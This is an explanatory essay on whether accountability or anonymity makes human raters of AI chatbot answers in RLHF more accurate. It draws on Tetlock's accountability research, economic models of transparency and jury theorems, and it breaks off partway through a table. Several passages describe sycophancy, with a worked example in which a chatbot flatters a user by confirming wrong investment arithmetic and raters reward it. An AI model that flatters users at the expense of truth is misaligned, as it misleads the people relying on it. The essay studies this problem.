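# Does accountability or anonymity make human raters of AI outputs more accurate?

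## How people rate AI outputs, and what accountability and anonymity mean

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to read pairs of answers and mark the better one. The requester is the company or researcher who commissions the work and decides on pay and further tasks. Developers use these choices as training data, so later versions of the chatbot tend to do more of whatever raters reward, including what they reward by mistake.

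Making raters answer for their ratings might reduce mistakes, because people may take more care when they could be asked to explain themselves. Hiding raters' names might also help, because people may be franker when nobody can hold a rating against them. Both ideas have been studied, but mostly with people judging things other than AI outputs. Whether either improves ratings of AI outputs depends on how the rating is done and on what "accurate", "accountable" and "anonymous" mean.

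### From one choice to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, people rank a model's outputs. Second, if several people ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train another model, called the reward model, to score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

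A rater sees a prompt, perhaps with the conversation that led up to it, and chooses between two answers. In an early project at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the rater marked a point on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no middle point for a tie. Bai, Jones and colleagues discarded comparisons where the worker was unsure which answer was better. Most of the detail in a rating never reaches the model because, as Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers reduce the scale to a binary signal, with one answer chosen and the other rejected. The resulting preference label, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) defines as a record of which of two outputs a rater preferred, doesn't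 include the rater's reason.

The reward model turns many such labels into scores with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters. (Readers who know the Elo ratings of chess players have met this formula already: Bai and colleagues convert between the two, and a difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.)

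Training then adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices more probable, with larger adjustments for less expected choices. In the example, a label for A pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27, and a label for B pushes them the other way with a strength of 0.73. A mistaken label therefore has a larger effect on an easy pair, where the scores already differ widely, than on a close one.

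In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to favour answers with high scores. No rater needs to read these answers, because the scores stand in for raters' judgements. Developers often repeat the process. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe building the chatbot Sparrow at DeepMind, where they repeatedly sent the improved model's answers to raters for new labels. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, so they depend just as much on the labels.

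Raters rarely deal with the developer in person. Lambert describes vendors who recruit and manage raters, follow long written instructions and deliver labels in weekly batches. A rater may therefore answer to the vendor's staff and never to the developer. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, and developers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Developers also use AI systems as raters, and Lambert says nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from humans.

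### How a label can reward flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth. Lambert lists it among the biases that pass from raters to models, and notes that instructions to raters often don't cover it.

Suppose a user writes that an investment fell by 50% and then rose by 50%, and asks for confirmation that the money is all back. Answer A agrees, praises the user for holding on, and says that the gain cancelled the loss. Answer B says no, because $100 would fall to $50 and then gain half of that, leaving $75. B is right, but A is warmer and agrees with what the user already thought. A rater who is in a hurry, or who shares the user's mistake, may well pick A, and the resulting label won't show whether the rater did the sum.

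Suppose 100 raters see the pair. If 60 of them pick A, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41, and training moves the chatbot towards agreeing with bad arithmetic. If instead half the raters do the sum and half click at random, about 75 pick B, which puts B ahead by about 1.10. Random carelessness shrinks the gap between a good answer and a bad one, while a bias that most raters share reverses it. The two problems may well need different remedies, because a measure that makes raters try harder could fix the carelessness and leave the shared bias unchanged.

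Ratings may also depend on whether the rater wrote the prompt. Lambert relays a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Someone whose prompt contains a mistaken belief is the person most likely to enjoy seeing it confirmed. But separating the two jobs is awkward in a long conversation, because the writer has to wait for someone else to choose an answer before writing the next turn.

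### What counts as an accurate rating

Accuracy here means agreement with a known right answer or with an independent expert standard. It differs from agreement with other raters, as the 60 people who picked A show. But many rating tasks have no right answer. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert asks which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and argues that developers turned to preferences for exactly this kind of question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that labels always express a preference.

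Coyne offers a way to sort this out by asking what the rater is there to do, and distinguishes three roles.

In the role of *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and they chose raters using a soft threshold of 75% agreement with the researchers. A rater in this role can be wrong only by misunderstanding the requester, who may overrule the rater freely.

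Raters who serve as *evidence* tell the designers something the designers did not already know. This may be a fact about the world, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, or about a community, such as whether people in it find a song lyric offensive. Coyne puts the work of Bai and colleagues in this category because they let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter workers by agreement, though they did ban a few who produced very poor data.

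The third role is *authority*. Raters in this role settle a question because they are a random and representative sample of the public, a sort of "mini-legislature". Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The election had a winner, but Coyne thinks the public deserves a say in whether a chatbot should take a stance on it.

Accuracy is a fully meaningful standard only for ratings used as evidence about facts. Ratings used as evidence about a community can be right or wrong about how opinion divides, but a single rater in the minority has made no error. When ratings are an exercise of authority, there is nothing for them to be accurate about. When they are an extension of the requester's judgment, agreement with the requester can look like accuracy. Requesters often check raters with gold questions, which are items with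 a known answer mixed into the ordinary work. The known answer to an item about a medicine's dose rests on pharmacology, but for an item about tone it is the requester's taste, and a rater who scores well has learned to predict what the requester prefers.

Whether raters should answer to the requester also depends on their role. Those who extend the requester's judgment should, but those who represent the public should not, or at least not for the content of their verdicts. To the objection that raters hired by designers can never have independent authority over them, Coyne replies that governments routinely set up independent agencies. The reply seems fair, but only if the raters' independence is real. Coyne also holds that selecting raters for agreement with the designers, and overriding them when they deviate, destroys the independence their authority depends on.

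For factual questions, Coyne accepts agreement between raters as a check because people who converge are probably converging on something real. This depends on how accurate the raters are and whether they judge independently. If three raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, less often than a single rater.

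In mathematics, a developer can often check answers automatically and build the pairs without raters. Human accuracy matters most where a right answer exists but no program can easily find it. A rater can be accurate without choosing a correct answer, since both answers may contain errors and the rater's job is then to pick the less wrong one. Raters' knowledge limits how well they can do this. Glaese and colleagues report that their raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement, even though the screen showed excerpts from web pages beside Sparrow's answers. They remark that human supervision works only if the humans are well-informed and motivated. Accountability acts on motivation and can improve knowledge only indirectly, when a worried rater looks something up.

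### The parts of accountability

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to someone, usually with consequences. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015), a review of research on organisations, divides this expectation into four parts: an evaluation may happen, an explanation may be necessary, reward or punishment depends on the result, and there is an audience, the person or body to whom one expects to answer. All four exist in the mind of the accountable person, so a company can make raters accountable by telling them their ratings will be reviewed, even if that is false, but not by reviewing the ratings in secret.

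Accountability also involves identifiability, which means that someone can trace a rating to the person who gave it. A crowd worker who faces gold questions is identifiable, expects evaluation and may lose work after too many errors. But nobody asks this worker for reasons, so by the standard of Hall and colleagues the accountability is incomplete and closer to inspection. Accountability can also be incomplete when a form asks for a rationale (the reason or quoted evidence behind a rating) but nobody reads it.

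Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, tried to separate the effect of being named from the effect of having to give reasons. They had 150 American students write a short essay on whether the United States should explore Saturn, and then grade it themselves. Some students expected to defend their grades under their own names, some expected to defend them in writing but anonymously, and some did not expect to defend them. On an 11-point scale, the named students gave themselves 7.2 on average, the anonymous defenders 7.9 and the unaccountable students 8.3. The difference between the last two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

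So being named seems to explain most of the effect. But among those told to defend their grades, only 28 of the 49 anonymous participants who answered the question believed they would have to, compared with 40 of the 45 named ones. The comparison is therefore a weak test of whether having to give reasons matters when people are anonymous. The researchers suspect that ordinary people do not separate being identified from having to justify themselves. Grading one's own essay modestly is also different from rating a chatbot's answer accurately, and the comparison used no independent grades to show whose were closer to the truth.

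Accountability varies in other ways as well:

- Pre-decisional accountability is accountability that the rater learns of before judging, and post-decisional accountability comes to light only after the rater has made up their mind.
- Process accountability means answering for how one reached a judgment, and outcome accountability means answering for whether it proved right, a contrast that the psychologists Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen draw.
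- The audience's own view may be known to the rater or unknown, and a rater who has read forty pages of the requester's instructions can often guess it.

### Anonymous to whom?

Anonymity, like accountability, requires an audience. Marx (1999), a sociologist, points out in the essay *What's in a Name?* that a person alone on a mountain top is not anonymous, because nobody is there to wonder who it is. Hansen writes, in a draft glossary of privacy terms for internet engineers, that a person is anonymous within a set of people whom a given observer cannot tell apart, and that the size of the set depends on what the observer knows. For example, if a vendor employs three raters who read Finnish, the vendor can narrow the source of an unsigned Finnish rating to three people, while everyone else can narrow it only to several million.

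Marx also lists seven kinds of knowledge that identify someone, and a legal name is only one of them. An account number lets others pay, penalise or block a person without knowing who they are. Some aliases can be traced to a name through an intermediary, while others can't be traced. Habits can also identify a person, so a rater might be recognised by a phrase that recurs in their rationales.

Crowd workers, whom requesters hire for small tasks over the internet, can be held accountable without being named. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, found 703 papers at three leading language technology conferences between 2015 and 2020 that used crowd workers, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The platform gives each worker a permanent 14-character ID, though researchers commonly think of these workers as anonymous. It sends the requester that ID with every finished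 task and links it to an account with the worker's full name, email address and bank details. It also reports how long each task took. A requester can thus follow one worker's speed and errors across thousands of ratings without ever seeing a name.

The public may also be able to trace the worker. Lease and colleagues discovered in 2013 that Amazon used the same ID elsewhere on its sites, so a web search for the ID could turn up the worker's product reviews, which could reveal who the worker was. Some researchers have nevertheless published worker IDs in papers and datasets. Shmueli and colleagues recommend that requesters store substitute IDs that nobody can map back to the originals.

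A worker ID is a pseudonym, a lasting alias that carries a track record but hides the worker's name from some parties. Other raters usually see neither the alias nor the record, the requester sees both, and the platform also knows the worker's name because it has to pay them. When an experimenter reports that "anonymous" raters did better or worse, the finding may apply to any one of these arrangements, and each can occur whether or not raters have to explain their ratings.

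| Who knows the rater's name | Nobody demands reasons | The requester demands reasons | The public or other raters demand reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A visitor to a website votes on two answers without logging in | A rater writes an unsigned rationale, like the anonymous defenders in Sedikides and colleagues | A rater posts an unsigned rationale, and readers dispute it |
| Only the platform or the requester | A crowd worker picks answers under a worker ID that carries a record of errors | The same worker adds a rationale to each choice, and the requester's staff read it | The requester shows the worker's rationale to other raters under an alias, and they reply |
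| The public or other raters as well | The requester publishes each rater's name and scores without comment | A publicly named expert explains a rating to the requester in private | A named expert signs a rating and defends it in public |

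## What theory predicts about raters who must answer for their judgments

In 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock proposed the social contingency model, a theory of how people cope with accountability. Tetlock thought psychologists had studied judgment as if people always decided alone, and suggested treating people who make judgments as politicians with constituents to please. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the 1985 essay, lists two core assumptions, that everyone has to account for their conduct to somebody and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. Tetlock also assumed that people prefer to use no more mental effort than they need. Under these assumptions, how people react to accountability depends on whether they know the audience's views and whether they have already committed themselves to a position.

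### Conforming, self-criticism and self-defence

People who know their audience's view before taking a position tend to adopt that view. This saves them the work of weighing the arguments, and the audience is unlikely to object. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, call this shortcut the acceptability heuristic. They also describe a more laborious way of conforming, in which people prepare for the conversation by imagining how the audience thinks and partly come to share its view. In an interview with Beck (2017) for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock compared some of these shifts to an elastic band, because people snap back once the audience has gone.

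Conformity can make labels more or less sycophantic, depending on what raters think the requester wants. In the investment example, answer A warmly confirms the user's bad arithmetic and answer B corrects it. A rater who believes the requester mainly wants a friendly chatbot will lean towards A, while one who believes the requester puts facts first will lean towards B, if they notice that B is right. In the elastic-band case, a rater could know that A is wrong, and tell a friend so, but still choose A.

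The long instructions given to raters usually show what the requester wants. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, note that laboratory experimenters have mostly made people answer for their methods without telling them which methods the audience approved of. They argue that in organisations, which often have well-defined standards, the same accountability could push people to conform to accepted practice even if it is defective. *Do the Right Thing*, which reports a simulated meeting with real advertising staff, offers some support. Accountability sometimes led the staff to stress the information that the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information.

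Conformity defeats the purpose of using raters if the requester wants independent evidence about facts, but it is not a fault if the raters' job is to extend the requester's judgment, in Coyne's sense.

People who do not know the audience's view cannot take the shortcut of adopting it. If they are still uncommitted, Tetlock expects them to engage in pre-emptive self-criticism, looking for weaknesses in their own view and anticipating the objections a reasonable critic might raise. A rater who may have to explain a choice to a reviewer of unknown tastes has a reason to do the sum before picking A, since "it sounded nicer" would be a poor defence if the reviewer has done it. But Tetlock and colleagues also considered that people might simply move to the middle of the scale to avoid a sharp disagreement. A rater could do this by marking A as only slightly better, but a binary label would omit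 the "slightly" and still wrongly record A as the better answer.

People who must justify a judgment they have already committed to put most of their effort into finding reasons why they were right, which is called defensive bolstering. Suppose a rater chooses A and only then sees a request for a rationale. The rater may write about A's encouraging tone and never recheck the sum. The rationale comes too late to affect the original choice, but writing it may make the rater less willing to correct the label, and perhaps more inclined to reward the same tone in the next pair. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which people committed the most additional resources to a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they faced a sceptical board. Crowd workers whom a requester can easily drop are in a rather similar position.

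These responses can mix. A rater might guess at the requester's view, lean towards it and still look for objections.

Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The form that helps requires people to know beforehand that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know. It also helps if people think the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy. If they think the audience has no right to influence them, they may assert their views more strongly or stop bothering with the task. This seems a real danger when a vendor's reviewer knows less about the subject than the rater does.

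The 1989 experiment supported the model's main predictions, but its participants gave opinions on political questions such as the death penalty, which have no answer key, and the researchers measured how complex their thinking was. The idea that self-criticism makes factual ratings more accurate is a further assumption, plausible only if the rater could find the right answer by thinking or looking harder.

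Tetlock and Mellers argue in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that unless accountability improves intelligence analysts' ability, or the information they use, it can only change which errors they make. Suppose a rater has to flag answers that contain a false claim, and half the answers do. How suspicious an answer looks follows a bell curve for both true and false answers, but false ones look more suspicious by one standard deviation on average. A rater who treats both errors as equally bad will catch 69% of the false answers and wrongly flag 31% of the true ones. If this rater then has to answer for every false claim that slips through, it makes sense to flag more. Lowering the threshold for flagging by half a standard deviation catches 84% of the false answers but wrongly flags 50% of the true ones. Overall accuracy falls from 69% to 67%, though a requester who looked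 only at missed false claims would think accountability had worked.

### What anonymity does to effort and honesty

Economists usually start from effort, which workers would rather avoid and employers cannot observe directly. In the simple version that Tetlock and Mellers set out, a worker's output y is effort a plus luck e, and the wage is w = s + by, where s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus for each unit of output. The worker chooses the effort that maximizes the wage minus the cost of that effort. If the cost is a²/2, the best choice is a = b. Under complete anonymity, the employer cannot trace good work to a worker and so cannot pay a bonus for it, which means b and effort are both zero.

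*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to preference labels. In its model, a company offers a rater a contract, the rater chooses a level of quality between 0 and 1, and the company's monitoring determines what the contract can reward. The model does not assume that raters intend to do bad work.

Raters may also work carefully out of interest or pride, which the simple formula leaves out. The argument supports making ratings traceable to an account, but not publishing raters' names. A requester can pay a bonus to a worker ID, so a rater under a pseudonym has the same financial reason to make an effort as a named one.

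Tying raters' pay to their reports can make them work harder but report less honestly. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) summarises a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, in which a worker investigates a question for an employer who already has an impression of the answer, and the worker has some idea what that impression is. If pay depends on the report, the worker slants it towards the employer's impression. If pay does not depend on the report, the worker makes the minimum effort but reports honestly. A requester who pays raters for agreeing with an expected answer would therefore get more honest ratings by removing that incentive, but the raters would take less care.

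In Prat's own model, people can suppress their honest judgment merely to look capable, even when the employer has no preferred answer. The main example is easy to adapt to a rater who must say whether an answer contains an error. Half the answers contain one, half the raters are skilled, and nobody, including the raters, knows which raters are skilled. Skilled raters notice every error, but they also see one in half of the error-free answers. Unskilled raters always guess. All raters want the requester to think they are skilled.

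Suppose the requester sees every report, later learns the truth, and expects raters to report what they think. The requester will conclude that a rater who misses a real error is unskilled, and that one who reports it has a two-thirds chance of being skilled. If the answer has no error, the requester's estimate of the chance that the rater is skilled stays at one half, whatever the rater reports. Reporting an error is therefore sometimes better for a rater's reputation than reporting none, and never worse. Even raters who see no error will then report one, and the reports will be right only half the time.

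If the requester instead learns only whether each report was right, and not what it said, raters do best by reporting what they think, and they are right 62.5% of the time. Prat concludes that employers benefit from seeing the consequences of a decision but can lose by seeing the decision itself. The example relies on skilled raters being better at recognising flawed answers than clean ones. If they were equally good at both, raters could safely report what they saw.

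This is hard to apply to AI ratings because requesters usually hire raters to get answers they don't have, so they rarely learn whether an ordinary rating was right. They can check ratings on gold questions, which have known answers, and a vendor could pass on each rater's score on those questions while keeping the individual choices private.

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher Nguyen raises a different worry, that experts often understand things outsiders cannot evaluate. A doctor comparing two answers about a drug might prefer one for a reason the vendor's reviewer would not follow. If the doctor has to justify the choice to that reviewer, the doctor has a motive to pick whichever answer is easier to defend.

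None of this settles whether effort or honesty matters more. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* notes that models of conformity such as Prat's leave effort out, whereas in an older model by the economist Bengt Holmström, people work harder the more their employer sees. But raters have reason to work harder when the requester who pays them can trace their work, and reason to be less honest when someone who expects a particular answer can trace it, and these may be different people. If the pressure comes from other raters, the requester can hide raters from one another and still keep a record of each one's errors. Effort and honesty unavoidably conflict only when the pressure comes from the requester.

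### Why better raters may not give better labels

Some developers have several people rate the same pair and take the majority answer. The case for doing this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that larger majorities are more reliable if each voter is more often right than wrong and the voters' errors are independent. With five raters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right if three, four or five of them are. There are ten ways to pick the three who are right, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so

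P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.65, the three terms are 0.336, 0.312 and 0.116, which add up to 76.5%. At p = 0.70, they are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 83.7%. If accountability raised each rater's accuracy from 65% to 70% and changed nothing else, the majority's accuracy would rise by about seven percentage points.

Now suppose accountability also makes all five raters give the same answer on half the items, perhaps because they all work out what the requester expects. On those items the majority is no more accurate than a single rater, so it is right 70% of the time. On the other half it is right 83.7% of the time. The average is 76.8%, so almost all of the gain is lost.

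| How the five raters judge | Each rater is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unaccountable and independent | 65% | 76.5% |
| Accountable and independent | 70% | 83.7% |
| Accountable, with the same answer on half the items | 70% | 76.8% |
| Accountable, with the same answer on every item | 70% | 70.0% |
| Same answer on half the items, where it is right 50% of the time | 60% | 66.8% |
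| Same answer on half the items, where it is right 90% of the time | 80% | 86.8% |

In the last two rows, the raters are still independent and 70% accurate on the other half of the items. These rows show how much the result depends on the accuracy of the shared answer. Conforming to a requester who is right 90% of the time is more accurate than taking the majority vote of five independent raters. The break-even point is 83.7%, the accuracy of that majority vote. A requester that accurate would probably need five raters only to save their own time.

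The assumption I would trust least is that unaccountable raters are independent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why secret voting does not guarantee independence. Voters who never speak to each other may still share evidence, concepts or a noisy room, and whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the others. Raters all read the same two answers and the same instructions. If unaccountable raters gave the same answer on half the items, their majority would be right 70.7% of the time. Raising each rater's accuracy to 70% without increasing that overlap would lift the majority's accuracy to 76.8%. The benefit of accountability therefore depends on how much overlap it adds.

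The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability c and otherwise judges alone, with probability p of being right. For raters, the opinion leader could be the requester. When the leader is wrong, a rater is right with probability (1 − c)p, which is above one half only if c is below 1 − 1/(2p). That limit is 29% for raters who are right 70% of the time when judging alone, and 23% for those who are right 65% of the time. If raters copy more often than this, a majority of a large group will usually repeat the leader's mistakes. Estlund cautions in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the mere presence of an opinion leader does not settle whether votes are independent, so a requester would have to measure how much raters' errors overlap.

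The effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), measures how many independent raters a group is worth, where n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between their errors. When five equally accurate raters give the same answer on half the items and judge independently on the rest, r is 0.5 and they are worth 1.67 independent raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and found that they were worth 2.18 votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the AI votes barely helped. For human annotators, Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 votes from ten labels per item, treating the annotators as interchangeable. People's errors do overlap, but they seem to overlap less than those of AI models.

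Hiring more raters does not solve the problem either. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a group grows, its chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of situations in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right. If most raters fall for a flattering answer, a larger group will choose it more reliably. The requester may not notice, because raters who conform also agree with each other more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a unanimous verdict from ten AI judges carried only as much evidence as the verdicts of 3.51 independent judges.

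Collecting only one label per pair does not avoid the problem, because the reward model trains on many similar pairs and learns any bias their labels share.

### Predictions to test

Theory favours accountability under these conditions:

- The rater could find the right answer with more effort, and learns of the review before seeing the pair. Accuracy should then rise on sums and checkable quotations, and hardly at all on questions that need knowledge the rater lacks.
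- The rater respects the reviewer but cannot guess which answer the reviewer prefers. Revealing the reviewer's preference should shrink the benefit wherever that preference is wrong.
- The reviewer's view is known but is right more often than an independent majority of raters. Here conformity should improve the labels.

It favours anonymity under these:

- Raters can already tell which answer is better but expect the requester, or other raters, to favour the worse one. Hiding their identity from that audience should help on these pairs and do little on pairs where the expected answer is right.
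- Raters will take care without being watched, or the payer can still trace their work through a pseudonym. If neither is true, anonymous raters should make more mistakes even on pairs where nobody expects a particular answer.
- The requester pools several labels, and accountability would make raters' errors overlap more. Named raters could then be more accurate one by one while their majority is no better, or worse.

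Sycophancy allows an unusually clear test of the social contingency model. A researcher could give accountable raters pairs of answers in which the flattering one is false, telling half the raters that the requester values warmth and the other half that the requester values correction. If raters conform to what the requester values, the first group should choose the false answer more often than anonymous raters do, and the second group less often. If accountability mainly makes raters try harder, both groups should choose it less often than anonymous raters do.

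## Laboratory experiments on the timing and the audience of accountability

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested the social contingency model and the ideas that led to it, mostly by asking students to judge people or policies. Few of the tasks had an answer key, although the one in the experiment closest to rating AI outputs did. Researchers therefore usually measured how carefully people thought, or whether they avoided a known bias, rather than whether they were right.

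### Before or after the evidence

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and asked them to predict how the same people had answered 16 more. One group believed all their responses were anonymous. A second group learned, before seeing any answers, that they would have to justify their responses. A third group learned this only after seeing the first 16 answers.

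The second group made more accurate predictions than either of the other groups, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. (Someone who feels 80% sure of each of ten predictions should get about eight right.) They also formed more complex impressions of the test-takers. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, report that this complexity helped to explain both improvements.

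The third group learned that they would have to justify their predictions after they had formed an impression but before they had predicted anything. This was too late to help, presumably because the impression was already in place. Raters of AI outputs should therefore be told that they will have to justify their choice before they read the two answers. A message shown between reading and choosing would recreate the condition that failed. Removing anonymity was not enough by itself, since the third group also expected to answer for their predictions.

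Participants in this experiment had the evidence they needed and could do better by reading it more closely, just as a rater can when checking a sum.

Tetlock had found a similar effect of timing in 1983, when 72 people played jurors in a murder case. Jurors who did not expect to justify their verdict favoured whichever side's evidence they had read first (a primacy effect). Accountability removed this bias and helped people remember more of the evidence. According to Psych Safety, jurors read the evidence more open-mindedly only when they knew in advance that they would be held accountable.

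Primacy effects could easily matter for sycophancy. In the investment example, answer A might open by praising the user and get the sum wrong three lines later. A rater who settles on A after the first line may read the rest generously, and accountability might help by keeping the rater undecided until they reach the sum. However, participants in the jury experiment were not flattered, and there was no known correct verdict on Mr Grey against which to score their judgments.

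In 1985 Tetlock studied a different bias, the tendency to assume that the writer of an essay believes the position it defends, even when readers know that somebody else chose the position. Accountable readers made this mistake less because they paid more attention to the pressure on the writer. But in later experiments, accountability alone did not eliminate the bias when participants had the essay to read. The parallel with AI ratings is loose, because a rater judges the answer and doesn't need to work out what its writer believes.

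Tetlock and colleagues note that accountability reduced overconfidence, whereas in other research overconfidence grew when a judgment became more important. Telling raters that a reviewer will ask about their choices may therefore have a different effect from reminding them that millions of people will use the chatbot.

### Known and unknown listeners

A 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger varied both the audience and when participants committed to a position. The 325 participants gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. The researchers told one group that nobody could trace their answers and that staff at another institution would analyse them. The other three groups expected a taped discussion in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. One group knew nothing about that person's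 views, one expected a liberal and one expected a conservative.

About half the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions, and the rest did so afterwards. Everyone who expected a discussion knew about it before taking a position.

Two coders scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. An answer that only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, one that also considered the other side scored 3, and one that explained when each side was right scored 5. The scale for positions also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal views.

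| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position marked first | Liberalism, thoughts written first | Liberalism, position marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Expecting to discuss their views with an unknown listener made people think in more complex ways, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before marking their position. If they marked their position first, their thoughts were simpler than those of the anonymous group, even though they had known about the discussion from the start. This is the defensive bolstering that the model predicts. Telling raters early about a discussion may therefore not help much if the form asks for their choice before their thoughts.

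The gain was statistically significant but modest. The average of 2.05 was well below the 3 that coders gave for clearly seeing two sides of a question.

Conformity was also modest. People who expected a liberal audience shifted 0.69 points in the liberal direction, and those who expected a conservative one shifted 0.43 points in the conservative direction. The researchers suspected that participants were less willing to shift to the right because the mood among them was mostly liberal. They were surprised that people who marked their positions straight away hardly conformed. If conformity were an automatic shortcut, it should have appeared in this group too, so it seems to have come from spending time imagining how the other person saw the issue.

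On this evidence, a rater who decides in twenty seconds might conform less to the requester's views than one who stops to consider what the requester would say. But a rater who has spent a day learning the requester's instructions has already considered that, so I doubt that deciding quickly reduces conformity much.

*The social context of accountability* reports an experiment in which 191 people rated job performance, some of whom expected a supervisor to review their work. Accountable raters who knew the supervisor's view gave lower ratings and were less accurate on one component of accuracy. A result on one component is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the model and comes from people giving ratings rather than political opinions.

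### Professionals who answer to different people

Brown's *Do the Right Thing* (1999) simulated an advertising meeting. The staff first gave their private judgments of 12 advertisements, then received market research and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how informative the research was and whether the staff expected to be held accountable for their predictions.

Accountability had opposite effects in different departments, although the staff had the same material and task. In the research and account departments, where supervisors tend to favour numbers, accountable staff gave the research more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did. In the creative departments, where supervisors tend to favour empathy and personal judgment, accountable staff gave it less weight than their unaccountable colleagues did.

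If half the raters on a project answer to a reviewer trained in customer service and half to one trained in fact-checking, accountability could widen the gap between the two groups' ratings. A requester might blame the extra disagreement on careless raters.

When the research was uninformative, accountable staff relied more on their own judgment. But accountability made them more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate, so a requester could not safely use their confidence to decide which ratings to trust. In Tetlock and Kim's experiment, by contrast, accountability made confidence more realistic, and it isn't clear which result would hold for raters of AI outputs.

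Accountability to someone with a known and mistaken view does not always produce conformity. Quinn and Schlenker (2002) first led participants through a task designed to make them think about either getting along with others or being accurate. Participants then worked on a business decision after learning that another member of their group favoured a particular solution, which was in fact a poor one. Only some of them expected to explain their decision to this person.

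People who had accuracy in mind and expected to explain themselves resisted the poor solution and made better decisions than the other three groups. Those groups all conformed, including the people who had accuracy in mind but did not have to explain anything. Apparently, neither the goal of accuracy nor accountability had much effect without the other.

This is probably the most encouraging result for a requester worried about sycophancy, because it involves a known audience, a wrong answer and a measurable improvement. It suggests that raters could resist a reviewer's preference for flattery if they went into the review trying to be right. But the accuracy goal came from a short exercise just before a single decision. It is unclear whether that goal would last through an afternoon of ratings, or hold up against a reviewer who controls the rater's next contract and so has much more power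 than a group member with a bad idea.

### Giving weight to irrelevant facts

Accountability can also do harm when nobody wants a particular answer. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, was cheerful and had never dated anyone for more than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of students had rated each extra fact as useless for predicting grades.

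The researchers told participants that the average grade was about 3.0 and that they could ignore any information they found unhelpful. Useless facts still pulled predictions towards the average, a pattern psychologists call the dilution effect. The effect was much stronger among students who expected a taped interview about their reasoning.

| What students knew about Robert | Distance of prediction from 3.0, anonymous | Distance of prediction from 3.0, accountable |
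|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
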